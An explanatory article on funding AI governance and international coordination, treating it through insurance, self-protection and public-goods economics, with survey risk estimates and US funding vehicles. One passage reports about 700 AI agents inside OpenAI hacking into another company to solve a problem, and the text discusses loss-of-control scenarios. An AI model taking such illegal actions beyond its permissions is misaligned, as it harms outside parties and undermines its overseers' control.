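# Funding AI governance and international coordination as a hedge against AI risk

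## What is being funded, and with what kinds of money

Donors, foundations, companies and investors fund artificial intelligence (AI) governance by supporting laws, institutions and agreements meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Many of these funders also pay for technical research into making AI systems safe. They make charitable grants, buy shares in companies and give money to politicians, and the law treats each of these differently.

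### The risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI, through misuse or loss of control, kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. Disempowerment means that people survive but lose any real say over their future.

In the misuse pathway, a person or group deliberately does great harm with a capable AI system. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) adopts definitions from the AI safety researchers Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, whose leading example of misuse is a terrorist who makes a deadly pathogen with an AI system's help.

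In a loss of control, an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. It pursues a goal that its makers specified badly or that has drifted, and people cannot stop it, perhaps because it appeared to be under control until too late. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains that people set the goals, but a system may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach them. It gives the example of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. This was a computer crime and far from a catastrophe, but it involved the same mechanism that worries researchers.

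Concentration of power is a slower kind of misuse. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A government or company whose AI systems do that work needs far fewer people, and might hold power that no one could take back. Conflict between states makes the other pathways more likely. Armies that fear falling behind may hand decisions to autonomous weapons, and developers in a race may release systems before making them safe.

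AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites what appears to be the same survey, with a median of 10% and the middle half of answers between 1% and 25%.

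That range is wide, and the evidence behind it is limited. About one in ten of the invited researchers responded, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 round framed its question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four different wordings got similar answers that year. This addresses the concern about a single phrase, but not the deeper concern that nobody has a track record of forecasting events like this one.

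Estimates of the risk also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a panel's answers from May and June 2026, defines it as AI causing the death of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. A permanent loss of human control that killed no one would not count. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid.

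Other surveys count much smaller harms as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collects the judgments of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts put the chance of harm on that scale by 2030 at 18% for AI-driven concentration of power and 16.6% for an AI arms race, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. The world has absorbed losses of $100 billion before, so these percentages are not comparable to the researchers' 10%.

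### The work

AI governance means the laws, standards, oversight bodies, company policies and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Governments hold most of the power here. The Forecasting Research Institute notes, for example, that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two models from the developer Anthropic. Donors can't issue such an order, but they can pay people to work out what it should contain, argue for it, and find out whether companies obey it.

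Suppose a proposed rule would require developers, before releasing a model, to test whether it helps people make biological weapons. Policy researchers first study whether such tests predict real danger. Lawyers draft the clause, and advocates take it to legislators. A standards body defines an adequate test. Evaluators run the test, and auditors, who should not depend on the developer for their income, check the results. The officials who receive those results need training, since few have worked with AI systems. Diplomats then try to get the same rule adopted abroad, sometimes after experts from rival states have explored it in unofficial talks. Because rival states will not take each other's word, verification researchers look for technical or legal ways to check that a party keeps an agreement.

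Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Its *Request for Proposals*, with a January 2026 deadline, covers technical AI governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis, and grants are typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders from the online grants platform Manifund, lists certificates for data centres, liability laws and off-switches among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies examine each other's security under independent supervision.

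Technical alignment research, by contrast, aims to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small example, pays for work on systems that accept correction and shutdown. In its first round it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund. On the governance side, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a pact that would bind all the relevant companies and governments. If adopted, the pact would make developers hold back even though no method for building correctable systems exists yet, whereas successful corrigibility research would produce a method that no developer is obliged to use.

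Testing is part of both technical research and governance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system evaluations and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as technical research topics, but a regulator would also need them to enforce the imaginary rule above. The document also has a heading for "verification", meaning assessing whether a system works as specified, whereas in diplomacy the word refers to the conduct of the parties.

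### The kinds of money

A rich person who wants to pay for work on AI governance and international coordination has to choose a legal form for the funding, which limits how the money may be spent. The rules below apply in the United States, where the largest funders are based.

A private foundation is a charity, usually funded by one donor or family, that makes grants. Donors get a tax deduction for their contributions. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, works closely with Coefficient Giving, and the couple provide most of the money that Coefficient directs. A private foundation must pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. It may not support candidates for office, and it owes a penalty tax on anything it spends on lobbying.

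Lobbying in this sense means trying to influence specific legislation, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. It does not include producing a balanced study of a bill, training officials, or urging an agency to write a regulation. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation, but only once the President's representative begins to negotiate it with other countries. A foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies a little, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. Foundation grants can therefore fund most governance work, but not an open campaign for a particular bill.

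A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which acts as its sponsor. The donor takes the tax deduction at once and may then spend years advising the sponsor where to send the money. Legally the money already belongs to the sponsor, which can refuse the advice. No federal law sets a deadline for paying out the money. An account may not make grants to individuals, so a lone researcher needs a charity to receive the money. Donor-advised funds also appeal to people who hold shares in a private AI company, because they can generally deduct the full market value of long-held shares they give to one. If they gave the same shares to a private foundation, they could usually deduct only what they originally paid.

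Some donors set up a limited liability company (LLC) instead of a charity, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015. The owner gets no tax deduction for moving money into the company, but the company has no minimum payout and does not have to publish its grants. It may also lobby, buy shares and, within election law, spend on politics. When it gives to a charity, the owner can claim a deduction.

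In a pooled fund, several donors let one team choose the grants. The Astralis Foundation, a British not-for-profit, runs one called Shared Horizons, with money from "well over a dozen donors across several countries", according to a description quoted by Manifund. It accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. The legal and institutional constraints of the organization that houses a pooled fund can make some grants difficult. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers partly blamed friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy.

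An equity investment buys part of a company, such as one that sells security tools or audits. A foundation can make such an investment as part of its charitable work if the charitable purpose comes first and profit is not a significant aim. However, a shareholder gains when public policy favours the company. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures donate the shares they acquire in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep their policy grants free of a financial interest.

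Political donations go to candidates, parties or committees that campaign for them. Individuals may make these donations but charities may not, and no donor can deduct them from tax. Federal law caps what a person may give to a candidate, but not what they may give to super PACs, which are committees that spend independently of candidates. Advocacy organisations with "social welfare" status (section 501(c)(4) of the tax code) fall between charities and campaigns. They may lobby without limit, but their donors cannot deduct what they give.

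### Pledged, committed and disbursed

A headline sum can refer to money that has been pledged, committed or disbursed. A pledge is a statement that someone intends to give, and it may carry conditions. For example, Tallinn's $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, depended at launch on $10 million from others. Money is committed once the funder has approved a particular grant, usually in a signed agreement, and the recipient can then start hiring. It is disbursed when it reaches the recipient's account. Funders use these words inconsistently, and a "commitment" in a press release is often a pledge.

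Accurate reports of the OpenAI Foundation's giving can differ by a factor of about four, depending on whether they count money announced or money disbursed. By late September 2026 the foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced gifts of $815 million, approved grant agreements for more than $750 million and disbursed nearly $200 million, according to figures that Manifund relays from the news outlet Inside Philanthropy. All three totals cover the foundation's whole programme, including medical research.

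Commitments that span several years cause a similar problem. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, or between about €7 million and €17 million a year. Some commitments are not made in money. The chipmaker Nvidia's $250 million for British research on the safety and security of AI agents is computing power, valued at that amount in the announcement. Other grants are recommended but not paid. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a recommendation it had announced days before, although a smaller, earlier grant to the same person had already been paid.

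### What a gift changes

Even a disbursed sum is only a cost. To judge what it bought, funders rely on two ideas from economics.

Marginal return is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar. Suppose a group trains 100 officials a year on a budget of $1 million, or $10,000 each. It has already reached the officials who were easy to recruit, so another $200,000 would train only 10 more, at $20,000 each. A donor who relied on the group's average cost would expect that gift to train 20.

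Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives $200,000 and 10 extra officials complete a course. If another foundation would otherwise have given $100,000, enough for 5 of them, the gift is responsible for only the other 5, at $40,000 each. The gift's impact also includes any good the other foundation did with the $100,000 it kept, though the donor will seldom find out whether that was a lot or nothing.

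Counting the officials trained with a grant is easier than showing that the grant prevented a catastrophe or got a law passed. A catastrophe that did not happen leaves nothing to count, and a law usually has many supporters who can each claim to have been decisive. Suppose a very rich person has read the surveys, believes the risk is somewhere between 1% and 25%, and is afraid. What can money do about it?

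## What it means to hedge against AI risk

In finance, a hedge is an investment that gains value if the outcome its owner fears happens. For example, an airline loses money when oil gets expensive, so it may buy contracts that pay more as the oil price rises. More loosely, a hedge is any spending to guard against a risk. The two meanings lead to different advice for a rich person who is afraid of AI.

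A person who wants to hedge against AI risk could buy an offsetting asset, such as shares in companies that would profit if AI replaced much of the workforce, or look for an insurer. They could build a well-stocked refuge in a remote country, so that a disaster would hurt them less, or pay for safety rules that make the disaster less likely. They could also spread their money over several options because they don't know which future is coming. People call all of these hedges, but some use the word for only one of them. InvestorPlace's *America Is Sleepwalking Into an AI Labor Collapse*, a stock newsletter, calls shares in the companies that gain from cheaper labour "the only true hedge" against such a collapse.

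Funding several approaches mainly protects a donor against being wrong about what works. Suppose a campaign for a domestic testing law and a campaign for an inspection agreement with a foreign government each have a 20% chance of success on a budget of $1 million. If the two are independent, a donor who funds both has a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. That is better than spending $2 million on one campaign if the extra million would raise its chance only to 25%. Much of the advantage disappears if both campaigns depend on the same election, and the donor gets nothing back if both fail.

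### Insurance, self-insurance and self-protection

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways of dealing with a possible loss in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Market insurance is a contract under which someone else pays after the loss. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, and self-protection makes it less likely. Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of the research that followed, *Prevention and precaution*, gives sprinklers and seat belts as examples of self-insurance and stronger locks as an example of self-protection. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some accidents and make others less severe.

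Economists compare these options by expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome to the person by its probability. Let *W* be the person's wealth, *L* the loss, *p* its probability, *c* the amount spent, and *u* the utility of a given level of wealth. For people who dislike risk, *u* flattens as wealth grows, so a dollar matters more to them when they are poor. Someone who spends nothing has an expected utility of

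(1 − *p*) · *u*(*W*) + *p* · *u*(*W* − *L*)

With market insurance, a premium of *c* buys a payout of *I* after the loss:

(1 − *p*) · *u*(*W* − *c*) + *p* · *u*(*W* − *c* − *L* + *I*)

With self-insurance, the size of the loss depends on the spending:

(1 − *p*) · *u*(*W* − *c*) + *p* · *u*(*W* − *c* − *L*(*c*))

With self-protection, the probability depends on it:

(1 − *p*(*c*)) · *u*(*W* − *c*) + *p*(*c*) · *u*(*W* − *c* − *L*)

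The last expression includes no payout and no reduction in the loss. A person who spends *c* on self-protection and is unlucky anyway suffers the full loss on top of *c*.

### Spending $2 million in three ways

Suppose a person with $100 million faces a 10% chance of an AI-driven loss that would leave them with $40 million, so their expected wealth is $94 million. They are considering three ways to spend $2 million.

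| Use of the $2 million | Wealth without the loss | Chance of the loss | Wealth after the loss | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | $100M | 10% | $40M | $94M |
| Buy fair insurance that pays $20M | $98M | 10% | $58M | $94M |
| Cut the loss from $60M to $40M | $98M | 10% | $58M | $94M |
| Cut the chance of the loss to 6.7% | $98M | 6.7% | $38M | $94M |

The insurance is "fair" because the premium equals the average payout, 10% of $20 million. It has the same effect on wealth as self-insurance, as long as the insurer can still pay. Self-protection has the same average result, but in the worst case it leaves the person with $38 million, $2 million less than if they had done nothing.

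How much this matters depends on the person's risk aversion. A common utility function represents it with one number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who cares only about averages. With a coefficient of 1, the person would accept a guaranteed $91.2 million in exchange for the original gamble. Self-protection raises that figure to $92.0 million, and insurance raises it to $93.0 million. With a coefficient of 4, the three figures are $74.1 million, $76.8 million and $88.0 million, so the more cautious person gains more from self-protection. At a coefficient of about 9, self-protection brings no gain, and anyone more cautious would rather keep the $2 million, because losing another $2 million in the worst case matters more to them than making that case less likely.

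Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, proved that more risk-averse people always choose more self-insurance, but not necessarily more self-protection. They also found that if people care only about the average and variance of their wealth, greater risk aversion raises self-protection when the initial chance of loss is below one half and lowers it when the chance is above one half. In the $100 million example, the initial chance is 10%, and self-protection reduces the standard deviation of wealth from $18 million to about $15 million, so by that measure it reduces risk. The one-half rule does not hold for people who give extra weight to the very worst outcomes. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, treats this as a trade-off between general risk aversion and a specific aversion to risk at the bottom of the range of outcomes.

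The answer also depends on when people pay. In the basic model they pay and face the risk at the same moment, whereas a donor to AI governance usually pays years earlier. Courbage and colleagues describe how this affects "prudent" people, who save more when their future is uncertain. If the chance of loss is around one half, prudent people spend less on self-protection than a risk-neutral person in the one-period model, but more in a two-period model, where they pay first and face the risk later. The two-period model is closer to a donor's situation, though a chance of one half is far above the 10% that the median AI researcher gave.

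Self-insurance may not work. If a refuge turns out to be useless, its owner bears the full loss as well as the building costs, so a very cautious person may reasonably spend less on it. The survey also reports a proof of this.

### AI shares as a partial hedge

AI shares come closest to being a hedge in the financial sense. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models why investors might pay extra for them. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface and most of one appendix. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest from his outline by repeatedly drafting and testing it, and he then corrected a handful of errors by hand. The tests twice caught invented data in the opening chart, which is a reason to check the paper closely, but its main price figures do follow from its equations.

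The model has a typical household and a group of AI owners. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the household's share halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. AI companies on the stock market pay 15% of all dividends before the jump and 32% after it. Their dividends therefore more than triple, while those of other companies grow by 20%.

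The household is poorer after the jump, so an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to it as before. AI shares then pay out more than other shares do, which makes them a hedge. The hedge is only partial because the household can't buy founders' stakes or shares in private companies, and some of the companies that will displace workers don't exist yet. If the household could buy all of these, most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear.

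With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, investors in the model pay $26.50 for each dollar of yearly AI dividends and $13.30 for each dollar of other dividends. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the prices are almost equal, at $10.40 and $9.80. A simpler formula in the paper, which assumes that the jump leaves the ratio of price to dividends unchanged, would put the AI price in the 1% case at about $76 instead of $26.50.

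The premium follows from the numbers that Chen and the agents put into the model, so it does not show that real investors are hedging. The paper notes that the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, has risen roughly 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that part of this gap reflects growth in earnings. Investors who expected AI companies to make a lot of money, and had no fear for their own income, would produce a similar pattern. If the model is right about the premium, the hedge is also expensive, because the same money buys half the dividends.

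The model then allows for extinction, in which case shares pay nothing. If one singularity in five kills everyone, the price per dollar of dividends falls to $20.50 for AI shares and $12.00 for other shares. AI shares then cost 1.7 times as much as others, down from twice as much, because they pay off only in singularities that people survive, and those are now less likely.

The paper's Proposition 3 extends the argument to politics. A household that cannot hedge may prefer to stop AI development, even when the good outcome is more likely than the bad one. In the paper's example, the household gives up 1% of its consumption forever to prevent a singularity that, if survivable, has a 70% chance of benefiting it. Chen writes in the preface that the proposition is incorrect as stated but holds without extinction risk, which his outline should have removed from this part of the model. One difficulty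 is that the paper gives extinction a utility of zero while its formula gives every living household negative utility, so extinction ranks above survival. The corrected version supports the modest claim that some people may want to slow AI down because they fear for their income and cannot insure it.

### Lost jobs and income

A financial hedge is most likely to work against displacement, because people who lose their income to AI can still use money. But AI shares may not protect them. Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes a future in which a stock market crash causes a recession and companies respond by replacing workers faster. Some research does suggest that businesses automate most during recessions. In that future, workers who had invested in AI shares would lose their wages and savings together. The railways also produced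 a bubble, even though they changed the economy, and its collapse led to the Panic of 1873. Fierce competition could similarly hurt AI companies by pushing down their prices until little profit remains, even if their products are everywhere.

Chen's model cannot produce this outcome, because it assumes that AI dividends grow when workers lose out. InvestorPlace considers a bubble that pops and still concludes that "capital wins", since cheaper AI would displace workers even faster. But cheaper AI may ruin the companies that sell it, even though it helps those that use it. In November, Fry (2026) wrote in *The Unlikely Stock That Could “Cushion” an AI Selloff*, also published by InvestorPlace, that the AI trade had "broken down" since a peak in July. A stock newsletter is weak evidence about the market, but a fall in price is an ordinary risk of buying shares.

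The people who most need this hedge own little of it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that entry-level workers were bearing the largest share of US job losses from AI, which Goldman Sachs put at a net loss of about 16,000 a month. Baby boomers, many of whom have retired, owned 54% of US stocks. The person with $100 million, by contrast with a young worker, probably gets most of their income from capital and may be able to buy the private AI shares that Chen's household cannot.

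Insurance and self-insurance work here as well. Unemployment insurance replaces some wages for a while, and savings or a second skill reduce the damage. Governments can do this on a larger scale. In Chen's paper, a singularity multiplies total output by ten but halves the household's consumption. The government taxes AI owners' consumption at 30% and wastes more than a quarter of the proceeds. Because output has grown so much, the household still ends up with about 3.5 times what it consumed before. Funding the design of such a tax is a form of self-insurance for society, provided the government can still collect it.

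### War and expropriation

War and expropriation threaten the hedge along with the wealth it protects. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. Some insurers sell cover for political risks, but a conflict between major powers could bring more claims at once than they could pay. AI shares look especially vulnerable, since the chips that AI companies need come from a few factories, many of them in Taiwan, and a government at war might take over the companies. Gold or land in a neutral country would be more useful, though its owner would still have to reach it and keep it.

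*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extends Ehrlich and Becker's distinction from individuals to countries. Shelters and spare power stations would be self-insurance for a country, because they reduce the damage a war does. An agreement to keep AI systems away from nuclear launch decisions would be self-protection. A private person can buy a little of this self-insurance, but can get this self-protection only by helping governments reach an agreement.

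The lack of insurance can make prevention worth more. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) repeats the economist Richard Zeckhauser's example of a community without fire insurance. The community willingly pays $12,000 a year to rent an engine that prevents one $10,000 fire a year. It loses money on average, but each household avoids the chance of a ruinous loss. With insurance, the households could share the cost of each fire, and the engine would no longer be worth its rent. A person who cannot insure against a war may likewise have good reason to pay more for prevention than their expected loss. This argument is weaker when prevention often fails, because the buyer can then suffer the disaster with less money left, as the very cautious person in the $100 million example could.

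### Concentration of power

Owning shares in whichever company ends up with most of the power would protect an investor only if they sold in time and moved the proceeds out of reach of whoever holds that power. The shares could rise enormously beforehand, but a share is a claim on profits that courts enforce, and a company or government that no longer needs anyone's cooperation can ignore the courts. Chen's tax on AI owners has the same problem, because it requires a government strong enough to make them pay.

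Insurance contracts depend on courts too. A refuge or a second passport might spare one family the worst, at least for a while. For everyone else, the useful protections are independent courts, limits on a government's use of AI against its citizens, and more than one source of advanced AI. These make a seizure of power less likely and limit what whoever seizes it can do. They are hard to add after a seizure, so someone has to fund them early.

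### Extinction

No financial asset would pay out after human extinction, because the companies, insurers and courts would be gone, and so would anyone who could spend the money. Cook and Graham's theory of insurance for things that money cannot replace, such as a life, explains why even fairly priced insurance would be worthless. In their theory, a person who can buy insurance at a fair price should buy cover until an extra dollar is worth the same after the loss as it is without the loss. If the loss makes money less useful, the person should buy less than full cover, and sometimes none. Parents, for example, have no financial reason to insure the life of a dependent child, however much they love the child. A dollar would have no use after extinction, so the right amount of cover is zero.

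Someone who expects extinction could do the opposite of insuring and borrow money to spend now. Cook and Graham mention the annuity, which pays its owner until death. Such a bet improves the years before the catastrophe but doesn't make the catastrophe less likely or less severe.

Self-insurance might help in some cases. A refuge that saved a few thousand people from an engineered pandemic would turn extinction into a smaller, though still terrible, disaster. A refuge would probably give only temporary protection from an AI system that had taken and kept control.

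That leaves self-protection, which can be very valuable even when insurance is worthless. Cook and Graham place the value of protection between what the owner would pay to avoid the loss and what it would take to compensate them fully afterwards. For a life, no amount of compensation may be enough. In the $100 million example, a cautious person might refuse to pay for self-protection because they would miss the $2 million after a loss. That reason doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to miss the money. If the only bad outcome is one in which money is useless, a more risk-averse person will pay more for a small reduction in its probability.

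### In what sense governance funding is a hedge

Most AI governance funding is self-protection. Tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on training and the verification of agreements are all meant to make a catastrophe less likely. Some of it is self-insurance, such as plans for shutting down a system that has escaped control or for supporting people who lose their jobs. None of it gives the donor an asset to sell when things go badly. Mission hedging does provide such an asset, because a charity using this strategy holds AI shares so that it will have more to give if AI becomes more dangerous.

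Governance work resembles a financial hedge in one way. An inspection agreement has little value if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, and enormous value if it turns out to be hard. The agreement therefore gains value in the feared state, if that state is defined as AI being dangerous rather than as a catastrophe having happened. But the gain is avoided harm, and it reaches the donor only as their share of everyone's safety. It also depends on the agreement working, whereas an ordinary hedge pays out whether or not its owner has done anything about the risk.

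AI shares and governance grants therefore cover different losses, and a person could reasonably buy both. Ehrlich and Becker found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, since people who can buy cover do less to shrink their losses. Insurance can, in some conditions, lead people to spend more on self-protection, or prevention. It would be risky to assume that AI shares have this effect, because a shareholder who profits from rapid AI progress may become less interested in rules that slow it down.

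Governance funding looks poor as a purely private purchase. The person with $100 million breaks even on average only if their $2 million lowers the probability of the loss by 3.3 percentage points, or about 333 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Each basis point is worth only $6,000 to them. One grant of that size seems unlikely to do so much, so the case for making it rests almost entirely on its benefits to other people. *Self-Protection and Insurance With Interdependencies* (2008) argues that people tend to buy too little prevention when it also protects others.

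## Why too little is spent, and how much would be justified

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good. One person's safety does not reduce anyone else's, and nobody can withhold it from people who did not pay. If a testing law makes an AI disaster less likely, the donor who funded the campaign for it becomes safer, but so do people in other countries who gave nothing and shareholders of a company that opposed the law.

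Even people without bad motives can free ride on public goods, enjoying a benefit that others pay for. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that a safer world is in many people's self-interest, but that few have a self-interested reason to work for one. Whoever does the work bears much of the cost and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians have little reason to step in while few voters know about the risk. AI companies have the same problem, because a developer that delays a model for testing loses sales, while its competitors and the public get most of the benefit of the added safety.

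In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. With an ordinary good, such as bread, each person should buy until the next loaf is worth no more to them than its price. With a public good, everyone gets the same amount, so the value of the next unit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Samuelson's condition is that society should keep buying until

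*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*

Here *MB*₁ is the next unit's worth to the first person, *MB*₂ its worth to the second, and so on, and *MC* is the unit's cost. A person acting alone stops buying much earlier, once the next unit costs more than it is worth to them.

### One grant and three payers

Suppose a $10 million grant lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. Donors who try to estimate such effects disagree widely. The value of the grant depends on who is paying.

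| Payer | What the grant protects, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of $10 billion | $100,000 of wealth | 1 cent per dollar spent |
| The owners of $10 trillion, acting together | $100 million of wealth | $10 per dollar spent |
| Humanity, about 8 billion people | 80,000 lives | $125 per life |

Someone with $10 billion would lose all of it in an extinction, so the grant, which is assumed to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, saves them an expected $100,000. To break even, they would need it to lower the risk by 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the assumed effect.

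The owner would also lose their life. A common estimate values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of their consumption. If the same ratio held for someone who spends $100 million a year, their life would be worth $18 billion to them, and the grant would protect $180,000 of that. If they valued the lives of four relatives just as highly, the total would be $900,000, still less than a tenth of the cost.

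The second payer could be a thousand people with $10 billion each. If they split the cost, each would pay $10,000 for protection worth $100,000. Even if only 200 joined, each would pay $50,000 and still come out ahead. But anyone who stayed out would get the same protection without paying, and if enough people stayed out for that reason, the grant would not happen.

Self-interest is therefore a reason for the rich to pay for AI safety as a group, but not for almost any one of them to pay alone. Someone who gives the $10 million alone is being generous, even if they call it a hedge. To act on their shared interest, the rich need a way to bind each other. A pledge that takes effect only if others give too, like Jaan Tallinn's for Lightcone Commons, is a weak version of this. Large shareholders can also press the companies they own, and governments can tax everyone. Pooling money helps less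 if one careless developer can undo everyone else's caution, because safety then depends on the weakest contributor.

### The value of a statistical life

Many governments use the value of a statistical life to decide what a small reduction in the risk of death is worth, for example when they consider a new crash barrier. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $11.8 million, which was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

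Even at the lowest American figure, the $10 million grant looks like a bargain for the US government. It would save 3,300 American lives on average, worth $23.1 billion. If the benefit came only after ten years and the government discounted it at 7% a year, the highest standard rate, it would still be worth $11.7 billion, more than a thousand times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate from published risk estimates that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

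A catastrophe on that scale would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 lives saved. At $7 million each, they are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years. With the paper's preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction in catastrophe risk, the Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

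This argument gives no weight to people who might live in later centuries. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the one often made by longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future. Many longtermists hold that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many future people would never exist. A government that acted on this view might have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for a minuscule reduction in risk, and voters would not accept that. Other longtermists reply that someone can value future people highly and still accept limits on what living people must sacrifice for them.

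Counting future generations changes which measures look worthwhile. A refuge that helps a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build it. But if Americans cared enough about future people to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That makes the claim easier to picture, but adds no evidence for it. The estimate is also of little use to a donor deciding whether to fund AI work, because almost all of the package's cost is for defences against pandemics. AI safety and governance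 get at most $10 billion over the decade. On the cautious valuation, that $10 billion would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself. Shulman and Thornley do not show separately that the AI work would achieve even this seemingly modest reduction.

Some analysts value a year of healthy life at about $100,000 instead of using the value of a statistical life. On that basis, the package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than its cost.

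Countries can free ride on each other, as people do. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### Jones's spending rule

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to answer that question for a whole country. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the GDP per person of about $85,000.

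In his model, a typical person has an income of *y*. They spend *x* on making extinction less likely and consume the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a first period of about ten years, with a probability *δ*(*x*) that falls as spending rises. The utility of consuming *c* is *u*(*c*), the utility of the rest of the person's life is *V*, and *β* is a number below 1 that discounts *V* because it comes later. The person chooses *x* to maximise

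*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) · *β* · *V*

At the best level of spending, one more dollar costs exactly as much utility as it brings:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) · *β* · *V*

The left side is the utility lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by *u*′(*c*) · *c* gives

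*x* / *c* = [−*δ*′(*x*) · *x* / *δ*(*x*)] · *δ*(*x*) · [*β* · *V* / (*u*′(*c*) · *c*)]

If *s* is the share of income that goes to prevention, then *x* / *c* is the same as *s* / (1 − *s*). The rule is therefore

*s* / (1 − *s*) = elasticity of risk to spending × risk × value of life in years of consumption

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is about 180, because $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. Jones puts in an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

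0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

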